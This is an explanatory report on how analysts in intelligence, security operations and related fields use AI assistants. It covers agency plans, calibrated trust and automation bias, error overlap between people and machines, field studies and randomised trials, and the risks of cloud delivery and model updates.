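# AI assistants for analysts: performance, trust, error checking and responsibility

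## What analysts do and what AI assistants now do for them

An analyst's job is to reach and defend a judgement from incomplete evidence so that someone else can act on it. Intelligence services, corporate security teams, investment firms and fact-checking desks all employ analysts. An AI assistant for analysts is software that searches, summarises, drafts, recommends or checks on their behalf. Many newer assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write prose from huge bodies of text. Imagery analysts also rely on computer vision, software that detects objects in pictures. Analysts use most assistants through the cloud, and a few experimental ones are worn as glasses or earpieces. Researchers who study these pairings repeatedly ask whether the person and the machine together judge better than either would alone.

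### From question to signed judgement

*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers and commanders cannot watch a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile site, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. They receive the service's judgement instead of examining the evidence themselves.

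In a hypothetical case, a defence minister asks whether a neighbouring state will test a missile from its coastal range within two weeks. The analyst first searches satellite images of the range, intercepted messages, the local press, shipping notices and reports on earlier tests. This may produce several hundred items. The analyst then sorts them, dropping duplicates, sending some for translation, and noting that three newspaper stories all rely on one unnamed official and so count as one source.

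The analyst then forms hypotheses. The activity at the range might be a test, a routine exercise, maintenance, or a show that the neighbour is staging for foreign satellites. To weigh the evidence, the analyst asks how much better each item fits one hypothesis than the others. Fuel trucks turn up before both tests and exercises, so they barely help to tell the two apart. But if notices closing the sea area are four times as common before tests as before exercises, an analyst who started at even odds between the two and then sees such a notice should move to four to one for a test. For most real evidence the ratio isn't known, and the analyst has to estimate it from experience.

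The judgement states how probable the event is and how solid the basis for that estimate is, two things readers often confuse. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. Our analyst might write that a test is likely, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is moderate because the best source is a single intercept. This goes at the top of the draft as a key judgement, the sentence or two that a busy minister will read. Colleagues and a supervisor then challenge the reasoning, trace the sources and check the draft against tradecraft standards, which are the service's rules on sourcing, uncertainty and alternative explanations. Finally, a named person signs off and becomes responsible for the product.

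Much of this work does not appear in the finished document. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* calls the rejected hypotheses and the weighing of source bias a "lost layer", and argues that good AI tools would let analysts record each step as they go. That would help reviewers a good deal. But a language model can also write a fluent paragraph about alternatives that nobody considered, which would look the same on the page as a real record.

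### Five kinds of analyst

The missile question is one for an all-source intelligence analyst, who combines every kind of reporting. Other kinds of analysts go through roughly the same stages at very different speeds, and they differ most in whether they ever find out they were wrong.

| Analyst | Typical judgement | Time allowed | When the truth arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-source intelligence | What a foreign government intends | Days to months | Late, in part, or never |
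| Imagery | What an object in a picture is, and what has changed | Minutes to days | Sometimes, from later images or reports from the ground |
| Security operations | Whether an alert on a network is an attack | Minutes | Quickly for many false alarms; months later or never for a missed intrusion |
| Finance | What a company will earn or is worth | Hours to weeks | At the next results for earnings; less clearly for value |
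| Fact-checking | Whether a public claim is true | Hours to days | Often at once, from records; sometimes the dispute never ends |

People learn when to distrust a tool through feedback. A security analyst who handles dozens of alerts in a shift will soon notice that the assistant misreads one kind of log. An analyst of foreign intentions could use an assistant for a year and never discover a comparable flaw. In intelligence work, a warning can also prevent the event it predicts, which makes a correct forecast look like a mistake. For example, a neighbouring country may cancel a planned test because a minister who was warned about it protested.

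A result about alert triage is decent evidence on speed under heavy volume but poor evidence on judging intentions. The same caution applies to experiments on students or paid online participants, who usually answer short questions with known answers and whose careers don't depend on how they do.

### What assistants do, stage by stage

In 2019 the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* described how AI agents might change an analyst's day. The software would learn what each analyst looks for, bring up new material without being asked, and alert analysts when their searches overlapped. The analyst and the software would generate hypotheses together, and the software would then search for supporting and conflicting evidence. Once the analyst had chosen a working hypothesis, the software would draft the report. The survey presented this as a research agenda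 and said that suitable autonomous systems might not yet exist, but ordinary products now do several of these tasks.

Triage, deciding what a person should look at first, is among the best-established uses of AI assistants. Officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in May 2026 that the security operations unit had gained more from AI automation than any other part of the agency, because analysts could separate threats from noise faster (CyberScoop, 2026). The CIA tried out translation and data processing, among other uses, in its recent projects, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The CIA also has OSIRIS, a platform that summarizes large volumes of open-source (publicly available) material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence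 but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS and explains that AI came into use first in imagery, signals and open-source work because these fields are rich in data and easy to measure. Rigorous analytic tradecraft has neither of these qualities and has proved harder to speed up.

Drafting and checking are closer to the judgement itself. An assistant can turn notes into a proposed key judgement, tidy the prose, or compare a draft with the tradecraft standards and flag a claim that lacks a source. The newest function is multi-step search by an agent, a system that chooses its own next action. Given the missile question, an agent would break it into smaller ones, run searches, open documents, search again if it had found nothing on shipping notices, and return an answer with links. Commercial products do this routinely. Defence agencies seem to have moved more slowly. In GovCIO's *DOW CDAO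 Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value*, officials reported early gains in data synthesis, but their more advanced agents were still in development.

### The CIA, NSA and NGA in 2026

The CIA has published the most ambitious timetable. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends for people to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the coworkers are due in all the analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, Ellis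 expects officers to manage teams of AI agents and the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reported only that AI generated the report, whereas Semafor wrote that no human took part. Neither outlet gave the report's subject or length, or said whether an analyst graded it afterwards. It could have been a digest of foreign press coverage or an estimate of a government's intentions, which would be very different achievements. The disclosure is good evidence that the CIA is willing to try full automation, but it doesn't show how well the automation worked.

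When the agency's leaders describe such plans, they also offer assurances about the role of people. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that humans would stay in the process. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and defends government networks, mainly wants AI to help with the volume of work. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to get through tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the aim is to enhance analysts and that a model cannot replace their creative thinking, according to GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran,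 China*. The trade site ExecutiveGov also quoted him promising that a human would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce. He was talking about compliance with the law, however, and checking for that would not necessarily catch factual errors.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, has gone furthest in routine use and has given the most figures. In *National Security Space Programs*, its deputy director, Brett Markham (2026), told Congress in March that automated tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. NGA Maven, a cloud-based platform that detects objects automatically, has more than 30,000 active users. Military commands told the agency that Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. The agency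 presented these figures itself, at a budget-season hearing. The testimony doesn't define "basic analytic work", and Markham gave no figures for accuracy.

Growing volumes of data are pushing NGA towards AI. Its director, Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp, testified in April that the volume coming into the agency will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, 2026). In May she announced a forthcoming "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization" and said that AI amplifies human judgement without replacing it (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). The blueprint had still not been released in mid-June, when Rear Adm. Michael Baker, who directs operations at NGA, said that every new hire must show some ability with AI and that existing staff must take training too (Nextgov, *Want to join NGA?*, 2026).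 Grace Dille of the trade outlet MeriTalk reported his description of the workflow, in which computer vision first helps the analyst know which images to look at, the analyst works out what they mean, and those observations go back into the system as data. The software therefore influences what analysts see before they make any judgement.

### Following and rejecting advice

Each answer an assistant gives is right or wrong, and the analyst either follows it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

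| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Calibrated trust means relying on the assistant as much as its accuracy on the case in hand warrants, which may differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 80 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 50 percent under thin cloud. An analyst who gives it 80 percent trust on every image trusts it too little in clear weather and too much under thin cloud.

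Complementarity means that analyst and assistant together are more accurate than either alone. Arithmetic shows why this is hard to achieve. If the assistant alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the analyst alone gets 70, the pair can beat 80 only if the analyst rejects more of the assistant's wrong answers than its right ones. If she rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, she must also reject at least 9 of the 20 wrong ones. If the assistant gets 95 right, rejecting five right answers cancels the benefit of catching all five errors. A pair that scores 75 in the first example does better than the analyst alone but worse than the assistant alone. An agency that only compares analysts with and without the tool will report that result as a success.

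Two tendencies lead people to rely on a machine too little or too much. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more reliable, and it leads to under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and checking, and it causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on wrong advice, as when the assistant labels a decoy as a missile launcher and the analyst reports a launcher. In an error of omission, the assistant fails to flag a real launcher, and the analyst, who would have found it by looking, does not look.

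The table has no cell for omission errors, and a log of accepted and rejected suggestions would not record them, because there was no advice to follow or reject. They are the more worrying kind of error for a workflow like NGA's, where software helps decide which images deserve attention. To find them, someone has to go back through the images the software passed over.

### The dispute over "teaming"

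Agencies often describe analysts' use of AI as teamwork. Bredenkamp wants every employee ready for "human machine teaming excellence", and the National Academies' committee hoped for "trusted teammates, not simply assistive devices". *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, goes further and describes a possible future in which people and AI collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence at the same time instead of in sequence.

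Some researchers think the teammate metaphor does harm. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), argues that designers should build powerful tools under human control instead of imitating teammates, partly because people remain responsible whatever the software is called. Unlike a colleague, an assistant has no reputation to lose over a bad call, and the analyst who signs the assessment bears all the responsibility. Calling an assistant a teammate may also encourage habits that work well with people but badly with machines. Among colleagues, a confident and well-organised argument is usually some sign of knowledge, but a language model writes that way whether or not it is right. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give its assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.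 An assistant's agreement can mislead too, because an assistant that has just read an analyst's draft may add no evidence, whereas a second analyst who reaches the same view independently does.

The case for the team metaphor is that agents, unlike spreadsheets, decide which documents to open next. Somebody therefore has to settle what an agent may do unasked, when it must report back and how the analyst can tell what it skipped. Research on human teams has studied such coordination questions at length, and one can use it without adopting the rest of the metaphor. Here, a human-machine team means only an analyst and an assistant working on the same judgement.

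## Deciding which parts of the work to give the assistant

An assistant that translates well may be poor at judging intentions, so whoever sets up a team has to decide task by task what to give the assistant. The natural order is to split the job into tasks, estimate how accurate the analyst and the assistant are at each, check whether they make mistakes on the same cases, and then assign the work.

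### Splitting the job and scoring the parts

The missile question from the previous section can be divided into finding items, translating them, spotting duplicates, listing hypotheses, weighing the evidence and drafting. A task is small enough when someone can judge the result right or wrong. For example, a colleague can check in ten minutes whether three newspaper stories rely on one source. It is much harder to check a judgement about whether the neighbour intends a test, and the usual substitute is to try the assistant on past cases with known outcomes. There are rarely many such cases, and a language model's training data may include their outcomes, which would inflate its score.

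Scoring the parts of the work separately can reveal large differences. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent they built and ran in the security operations centre of a large university. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets (records of individual alerts). In their closing reports, the analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 91 percent of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67 percent and its recommended action on 69 percent, so they evidently valued its investigation more than its judgment.

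A single accuracy figure can be badly misleading when the target is rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one working centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, software that dismissed every alert would be 99.99 percent accurate but would catch no attacks. A filter that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless alerts would still send analysts about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate scores, and someone has to decide how many hours of wasted reading are acceptable to avoid one missed attack.

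### How far two judges can improve on one

Suppose an analyst is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an assistant is right on 90. The best they could do together depends on their error overlap, which is how often both are wrong on the same question.

| Out of 100 questions | Errors independent | Every assistant error is also an analyst error |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the assistant right | 18 | 10 |
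| Only the analyst right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| **Ceiling for the pair** | **98** | **90** |

The highest accuracy an analyst and an assistant can reach together is the share of questions that at least one of them gets right. Suppose the analyst is wrong on 20 percent of questions and the assistant on 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of the questions, and the pair could in principle reach 98 percent. If every assistant error is also an analyst error, the maximum is 90 percent, which the assistant reaches alone. The analyst then makes the result worse whenever she overrules the assistant.

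A high maximum score doesn't help much unless the analyst can tell who is right when she and the assistant disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 questions. Always siding with the assistant gets 18 of those right, for a total of 90 correct answers. Tossing a coin gets about 13 right, for a total of about 85. To beat the assistant, the analyst has to settle at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly, all on questions that she or the assistant has already got wrong.

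Managers can measure overlap by giving the analyst and the assistant the same known-answer cases, keeping each from seeing the other's answers, and counting the shared errors. If the analyst misses 40 of 200 cases and the assistant misses 20, independent errors would overlap on about 4 cases. If they share 15 errors instead, the ceiling on the pair's accuracy is 92.5 percent. Overlap is likely to be higher than it would be with independent errors, because some cases are hard for everybody and because an assistant that uses the same press and intercepts as the analyst will tend to be misled by the same planted story. Giving the assistant different material may therefore help the pair more than a small gain in its accuracy.

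### What analysts in security centres do with assistants

Much of the field evidence comes from security operations, but there is less of it than the volume of research suggests. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset came from production settings. Most relied on public benchmarks or simulations.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire asked the language model GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. About 31 percent of the questions concerned computer commands, which analysts typically pasted in and asked GPT-4 to explain. Another 22 percent asked for help with wording, and 11 percent concerned scripts and other code. Most exchanges were short. Of the 45 analysts, 34 were light users, while one sent about 600 questions.

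The analysts mostly used GPT-4 to understand evidence, and seldom to decide a case. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes this as a preference for evidence and context over direct answers. That may well be right, but the firm's rules also encouraged this kind of use. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to the firm's systems, and analysts could not paste in confidential material, so they would have found it hard to ask whether a particular customer was under attack. Singh and colleagues studied behaviour and did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or how much time they saved.

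Practitioners divide the work in a similar way. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 people who work in security centres, most valued language models for reports and summaries of threats, but most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Such opinions can change once a tool fits the work. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's security centre, where they and the staff built tools for writing database queries, finding the company's devices and tracing the root causes of incidents. The staff were sceptical at first but became regular users. People also adopt tools that are wrong, however, so these findings do not show how accurate the assistants were.

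The university study by Banstola and colleagues shows in more detail why analysts and an assistant disagree. The fieldwork lasted fourteen months, and analysts other than the researchers used the agent during the last four. The agent looked up internet addresses in threat databases, searched the network logs, identified the device involved and drafted a report. It labelled 40 of the 108 tickets uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule, which flags a service for opening a tunnel into a private network. The analysts knew that students at the university set up such tunnels all the time, though one might be alarming on a bank's network. None of the databases the agent could search contained this information about the students.

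In seven tickets the agent reported an attack and the analyst closed the case as benign. The researchers judged one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six a matter of judgement. Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so agreement on 67 percent of verdicts does not mean the agent was 67 percent accurate. The analysts had also read the agent's reasoning before deciding, which may have led them to make some mistakes.

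The figures on time need similar care. Three analysts closed enough tickets to compare.

| Analyst | Tickets | Measured median with the agent | Analyst's estimate of time by hand | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour for a new kind of ticket | About 40 percent |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

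Banstola and colleagues put the time saving at 30 to 50 percent, but that figure compares measured median times with the agent to remembered times without it. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. But the analysts chose which tickets to give it, and it will look faster if they picked the easy ones. A5's result could mean a real saving on complex tickets or a loss on routine ones. A centre could find out by timing a random selection of tickets with and without the agent.

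### A randomised trial of phishing triage

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran a randomized experiment for Microsoft on one of the company's own products, an AI agent that sorts emails reported as suspicious. He recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without AI. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The other 59 got the same order but no verdicts, and did not know that AI had arranged the queue. The agent had made no errors on the sample, so Bono planted two in every queue by treating one malicious email as if the agent had classified it as safe, and one safe email as if the agent had classified it as malicious.

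The headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, is an estimate. The analysts in the trial reviewed the whole queue, and Bono then calculated what their rate would have been if they had skipped every email the agent cleared, assuming a flawless agent. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of attacks, the multiple falls to 3.1. Around four-fifths of the gain comes from the emails that people no longer read. When they did read everything, the group with verdicts finished about 11 percent sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

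The accuracy figures are based on what the analysts actually did. When the agent correctly cleared a safe email, analysts who saw its verdict also judged the email safe 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in the control group. When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 percent of the time, while the control group missed the same kind of email 17 percent of the time.

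Applying these rates to a full queue gives roughly 68 percent correct for analysts alone, 83 percent for analysts who saw the agent's verdicts, and 92 percent for the agent alone with its two planted errors. The verdicts made analysts much more accurate, but still less accurate than the agent alone. Almost all of the analysts' improvement came from fewer false alarms, since they caught about four in five attacks with or without the verdicts.

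Bono concludes that people should stop reviewing the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. This is a crude form of routing by confidence, in which the assistant settles the cases it is sure of and people get the rest. It makes sense if the agent rarely misses an attack, but the case is weaker if the agent misses 20 in every 100. At the trial's rates, analysts would then catch about 70 of the 100 attacks if nobody reviewed the cleared emails, and about 81 if people reviewed them. Whether catching eleven more attacks justifies the extra reading depends on how much harm a successful attack does. A centre could also have people check a sample of cleared emails without showing them the agent's verdict, since the control group caught 83 percent of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared.

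*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports an earlier Microsoft experiment that also measured gains from using an assistant. Accuracy improved by about 35 percent and task time fell by about 30 percent. However, the participants were administrators fixing sign-in and device problems, which is fairly different from working out what an adversary is doing.

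### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

The phishing result, in which analysts with AI beat analysts alone but not the AI alone, fits a pattern found in earlier experiments. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

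Combining people with AI lowered average performance on decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting an outcome. It raised average performance on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, but few of the experiments covered these tasks and the gain could have been due to chance. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task, while adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's assistants, so the averages describe older systems. The finding about who was better may have become more relevant, because AI has overtaken people on more tasks.

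*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to offer one explanation for why analyst-assistant pairs lose accuracy. In the model, evidence consists of separate clues, some held by the analyst and some by the assistant. The overlap is the share of the assistant's clues that the analyst already has. A perfectly rational analyst would count each shared clue once, but an analyst with what economists call correlation neglect treats the assistant's opinion as new evidence and counts the shared clues twice.

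Double-counting evidence can reverse a judgement as well as inflate confidence in it. Suppose a notice closing the sea area favours a missile test over an exercise by four to one, while an intercept that only the analyst has seen favours an exercise by six to one. If she started at even odds, she should now favour an exercise by six to four. The assistant has read only the notice and reports odds of four to one for a test. If she multiplies her odds by the assistant's, she counts the notice twice and switches to favouring a test by sixteen to six, without any new evidence.

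In the model, a more capable assistant is one that sees more clues. Write *h* for the analyst's capability, *a* for the assistant's and *λ* for the overlap. Someone working alone with capability *h* is right with probability Φ(√(*h*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An analyst who trusts the assistant fully and ignores the overlap is right with probability

Φ( (*h* + *a*) / √(2(*h* + *a* + 2*λa*)) ).

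The term 2*λa* is the penalty for double-counting. The table applies the formula to an analyst who is right 76 percent of the time when she works alone and who already has 90 percent of the assistant's clues.

| Assistant alone | Pair, counting shared clues twice | Pair, counting shared clues once |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% (a coin toss) | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 64.7% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
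| 76.0% | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| 77.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% |

As the assistant improves from useless to mediocre, the pair gets slightly worse, because for each new clue the assistant repeats nine that the analyst already had, and she counts them twice. With further improvement, the pair recovers and briefly does better than either alone. Then the assistant overtakes the pair, and adding the analyst's evidence to its answer only introduces errors. If the analyst fully trusts the assistant, double-counting can make the pair worse only when the overlap exceeds one half. This threshold rises if she gives the assistant's opinion less weight, so some distrust protects people who double-count. Even at 90 percent overlap, though, the loss is less than one percentage point.

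The harm is a theoretical result. Kong and colleagues found a different problem in data from an existing experiment, in which paid online participants answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent with the AI, but participants gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was 13 percent for the weaker AI and 7 percent for the stronger one, GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 88 percent, compared with 85 percent for people using it. In a simulation, a rule that weighted GPT-4o's answers properly closed most of that gap. The same rule did slightly worse than real people with the weaker AI, probably because people could read the AI's reasoning and spot the bad answers.

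Intelligence analysts may be more exposed to double-counting than those participants were. An assistant that summarises the analyst's own file has close to 100 percent overlap with her information, so its agreement gives her almost no new information. An assistant that goes through thousands of foreign-language shipping notices she will never read has very little overlap. Kong and colleagues recommend training AI to supply what people lack. A manager who can't retrain a model can come closest to this by choosing what material to give it.

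### What makes people hand over a decision

The calculations so far assume that someone chooses a sensible division of labour. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which they watched people make that choice under pressure. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. Most of the AI teammates were built on models that newer ones have since overtaken, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question writers targeted the weaknesses of both people and machines.

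In one kind of round, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the team lost points and could not try that question again. Teams could not see an AI's answer in advance, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game, so a team that left it unmuted was delegating to it. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. Teams were also more likely to mute an AI on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning.

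The teams made fairly good choices about muting their AIs. Eight of the nine scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout, and those eight captured 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points its AIs would have won. The teams' timing was poor, with 73 percent of muting decisions coming later than the ideal moment. Some of that delay is unavoidable, since a team has to see an AI fail a few times before it has a reason to mute it.

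In the other kind of round, a team agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AIs and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, a randomly chosen AI 59.4 percent and the final answers 81.7 percent. The measured ceiling was 81.2 percent, the share of questions on which at least one member, human or AI, had started with the right answer. The teams slightly exceeded it because discussion sometimes produced a right answer that nobody had started with, which the ceiling calculation does not allow for.

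The same figures show how much the people's errors overlapped with the AIs'. Both AIs were wrong together on 22.4 percent of the questions, and the people's first answers were wrong on 57.2 percent. If those errors had been independent, everyone would have been wrong on 12.8 percent of the questions. The actual figure was 18.8 percent, so overlap lowered the ceiling by six points. The people's own answers raised the ceiling by less than four points above what the two AIs offered between them, and people contributed more by choosing well between the AIs' answers.

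When teams revised an answer, the most common reason was that the AIs agreed. Teams could also be misled when an AI agreed with them. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time. This resembles correlation neglect, because the teams treated a shared mistake as independent confirmation.

When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time at the start of the tournament and 75 percent by the end. They relied most on each AI's recent accuracy, which they could judge because quiz players learn the correct answer within seconds. An analyst of foreign intentions rarely gets such feedback, so she may have no measure of an assistant's recent accuracy unless her agency tests it on cases with known answers.

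### Assigning the work as assistants improve

Some intelligence professionals expect AI to continue taking on more of the work. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an essay in the CIA's journal, describes three phases. AI first takes over repetitive processing while officers verify its output. It then becomes a collaborator, and officers guide its hypotheses. Finally, it acts as a strategic partner that monitors events and develops plans, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. The CIA has stated a similar ambition, to have officers manage teams of AI agents.

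The best argument for this view is speed. If an adversary collects, analyses and acts at the same time, a service that waits for a person at every stage will deliver good assessments too late. The experiments also partly support it, because once an assistant is clearly better than the analyst at a task, her corrections tend to lower the quality. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, makes a related case for radical change in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, where he warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

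However, Grunspan and colleagues offer no data, and the analysts in the phishing trial did badly at oversight. They missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, even though they had been told how often it was wrong and were paid for accuracy. Putting people in charge of checking is not a safe default if checking is the part they do worst. In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objects to Grunspan and colleagues' proposal that human-machine teams should shape an adversary's behaviour as well as understand it, arguing that this blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. A team that has designed an intervention has a stake in reporting that it worked.

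Martin's account of intelligence as delegation suggests a more cautious rule, that analysts should delegate tasks that match their expertise. Because the university analysts knew their students, they could safely use a draft that called a tunnel suspicious. A newcomer might have escalated all fifteen tickets. Likewise, a specialist in a country's missile programme will notice when the assistant mistranslates the name of an engine part. But this rule gives the most help to the people who need it least. It also depends on expertise that analysts may lose if they stop doing the work themselves.

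RAND, the American research organisation, suggests mapping the sense-making workflow, finding where work piles up, and fitting the tool to that point. This makes sense, because if supervisors can review five reports a day, an assistant that doubles the number of drafts only lengthens the queue for review. The Cipher Brief similarly observes that AI has sped up some stages of intelligence work far more than others. The phishing trial is also consistent with this approach, since most of the calculated gain came from shortening the queue. But a map of bottlenecks only shows where help would be valuable, not whether the assistant is any good at the work there. In an intelligence service, the slowest stage may well be the careful weighing of evidence, which also has the fewest marked answers to check the assistant against.

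For the missile question, a manager could reasonably start by having the assistant search, translate, find duplicates and write the first draft. Colleagues can check all of this work, and the security studies show analysts regularly using similar help. The assistant should mainly read material the analyst has not read. She should keep judging the neighbour's intentions herself for now, because the field studies and trials covered alerts, emails and quiz questions, and none tested a similar judgement. The assistant might be better at it than she is. A service with records of old forecasts could find out by having both answer the same past questions separately, using cases too obscure or too secret for the model to have read about.

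## Choosing cloud delivery: updates, outages, shared errors and logs

Most assistants run in the cloud. The analyst's computer sends each question to a remote server, which runs the language model and returns the answer. The server may belong to a commercial provider or to the agency. Intelligence services also use isolated classified clouds, which hold secret material and have no connection to the public internet. Agencies are still moving to the cloud. *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Amazon has announced a $1 billion incentive programme to help intelligence agencies migrate, and that the CIA plans to use it.

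Hundreds of analysts can share one cloud model, which is cheaper than equipping each of them separately and lets engineers fix a fault once for everybody. But a bad update or a break-in also affects all of them at once.

### The path of a query

Suppose the analyst working on the missile question asks her assistant which recent notices close the sea near the test range. Her question passes through roughly these stages.

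| Stage | What happens | What is held there |
|---|---|---|
| Application on her screen | Adds her identity and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model | Her copy of the conversation |
| Search service | Finds passages that she has clearance to read and attaches them | The agency's documents |
| Gateway | Checks the request against rules and chooses a model | Usually the main log: who asked what, when, and of which model |
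| Model server | Runs one version of the model on the question and the passages | The weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds, and a temporary copy of the text |
| Return | Filters the answer and displays it with links | A further log entry: the answer, and perhaps whether she kept it |

The model's weights do not change as it answers an analyst. But a commercial provider may keep the text of the exchange for a while, and the contract should specify how long and whether the provider may train on it.

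An assistant can start behaving differently even when its weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that a provider can also rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter, alter the search or send requests to a different model.

### Updates that undo what analysts have learned

An analyst who has used an assistant for months knows roughly where it goes wrong. An update can raise the assistant's average accuracy and still make that knowledge out of date. For example, if the old version got 80 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 88, the update may have fixed 13 errors and introduced 5. The 5 new errors are more dangerous than the old ones because they occur in the kinds of answers she has learned not to check.

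Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a new error a negative flip. They compared old and new versions of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the five main comparisons, the update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet each update broke at least 8 percent of the old version's correct answers on one set of programming problems and at least 5 percent on another. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, reliably predicted which answers would break. The models were far smaller than those behind commercial assistants and answered without extended reasoning, so the rates may differ for an agency's assistant.

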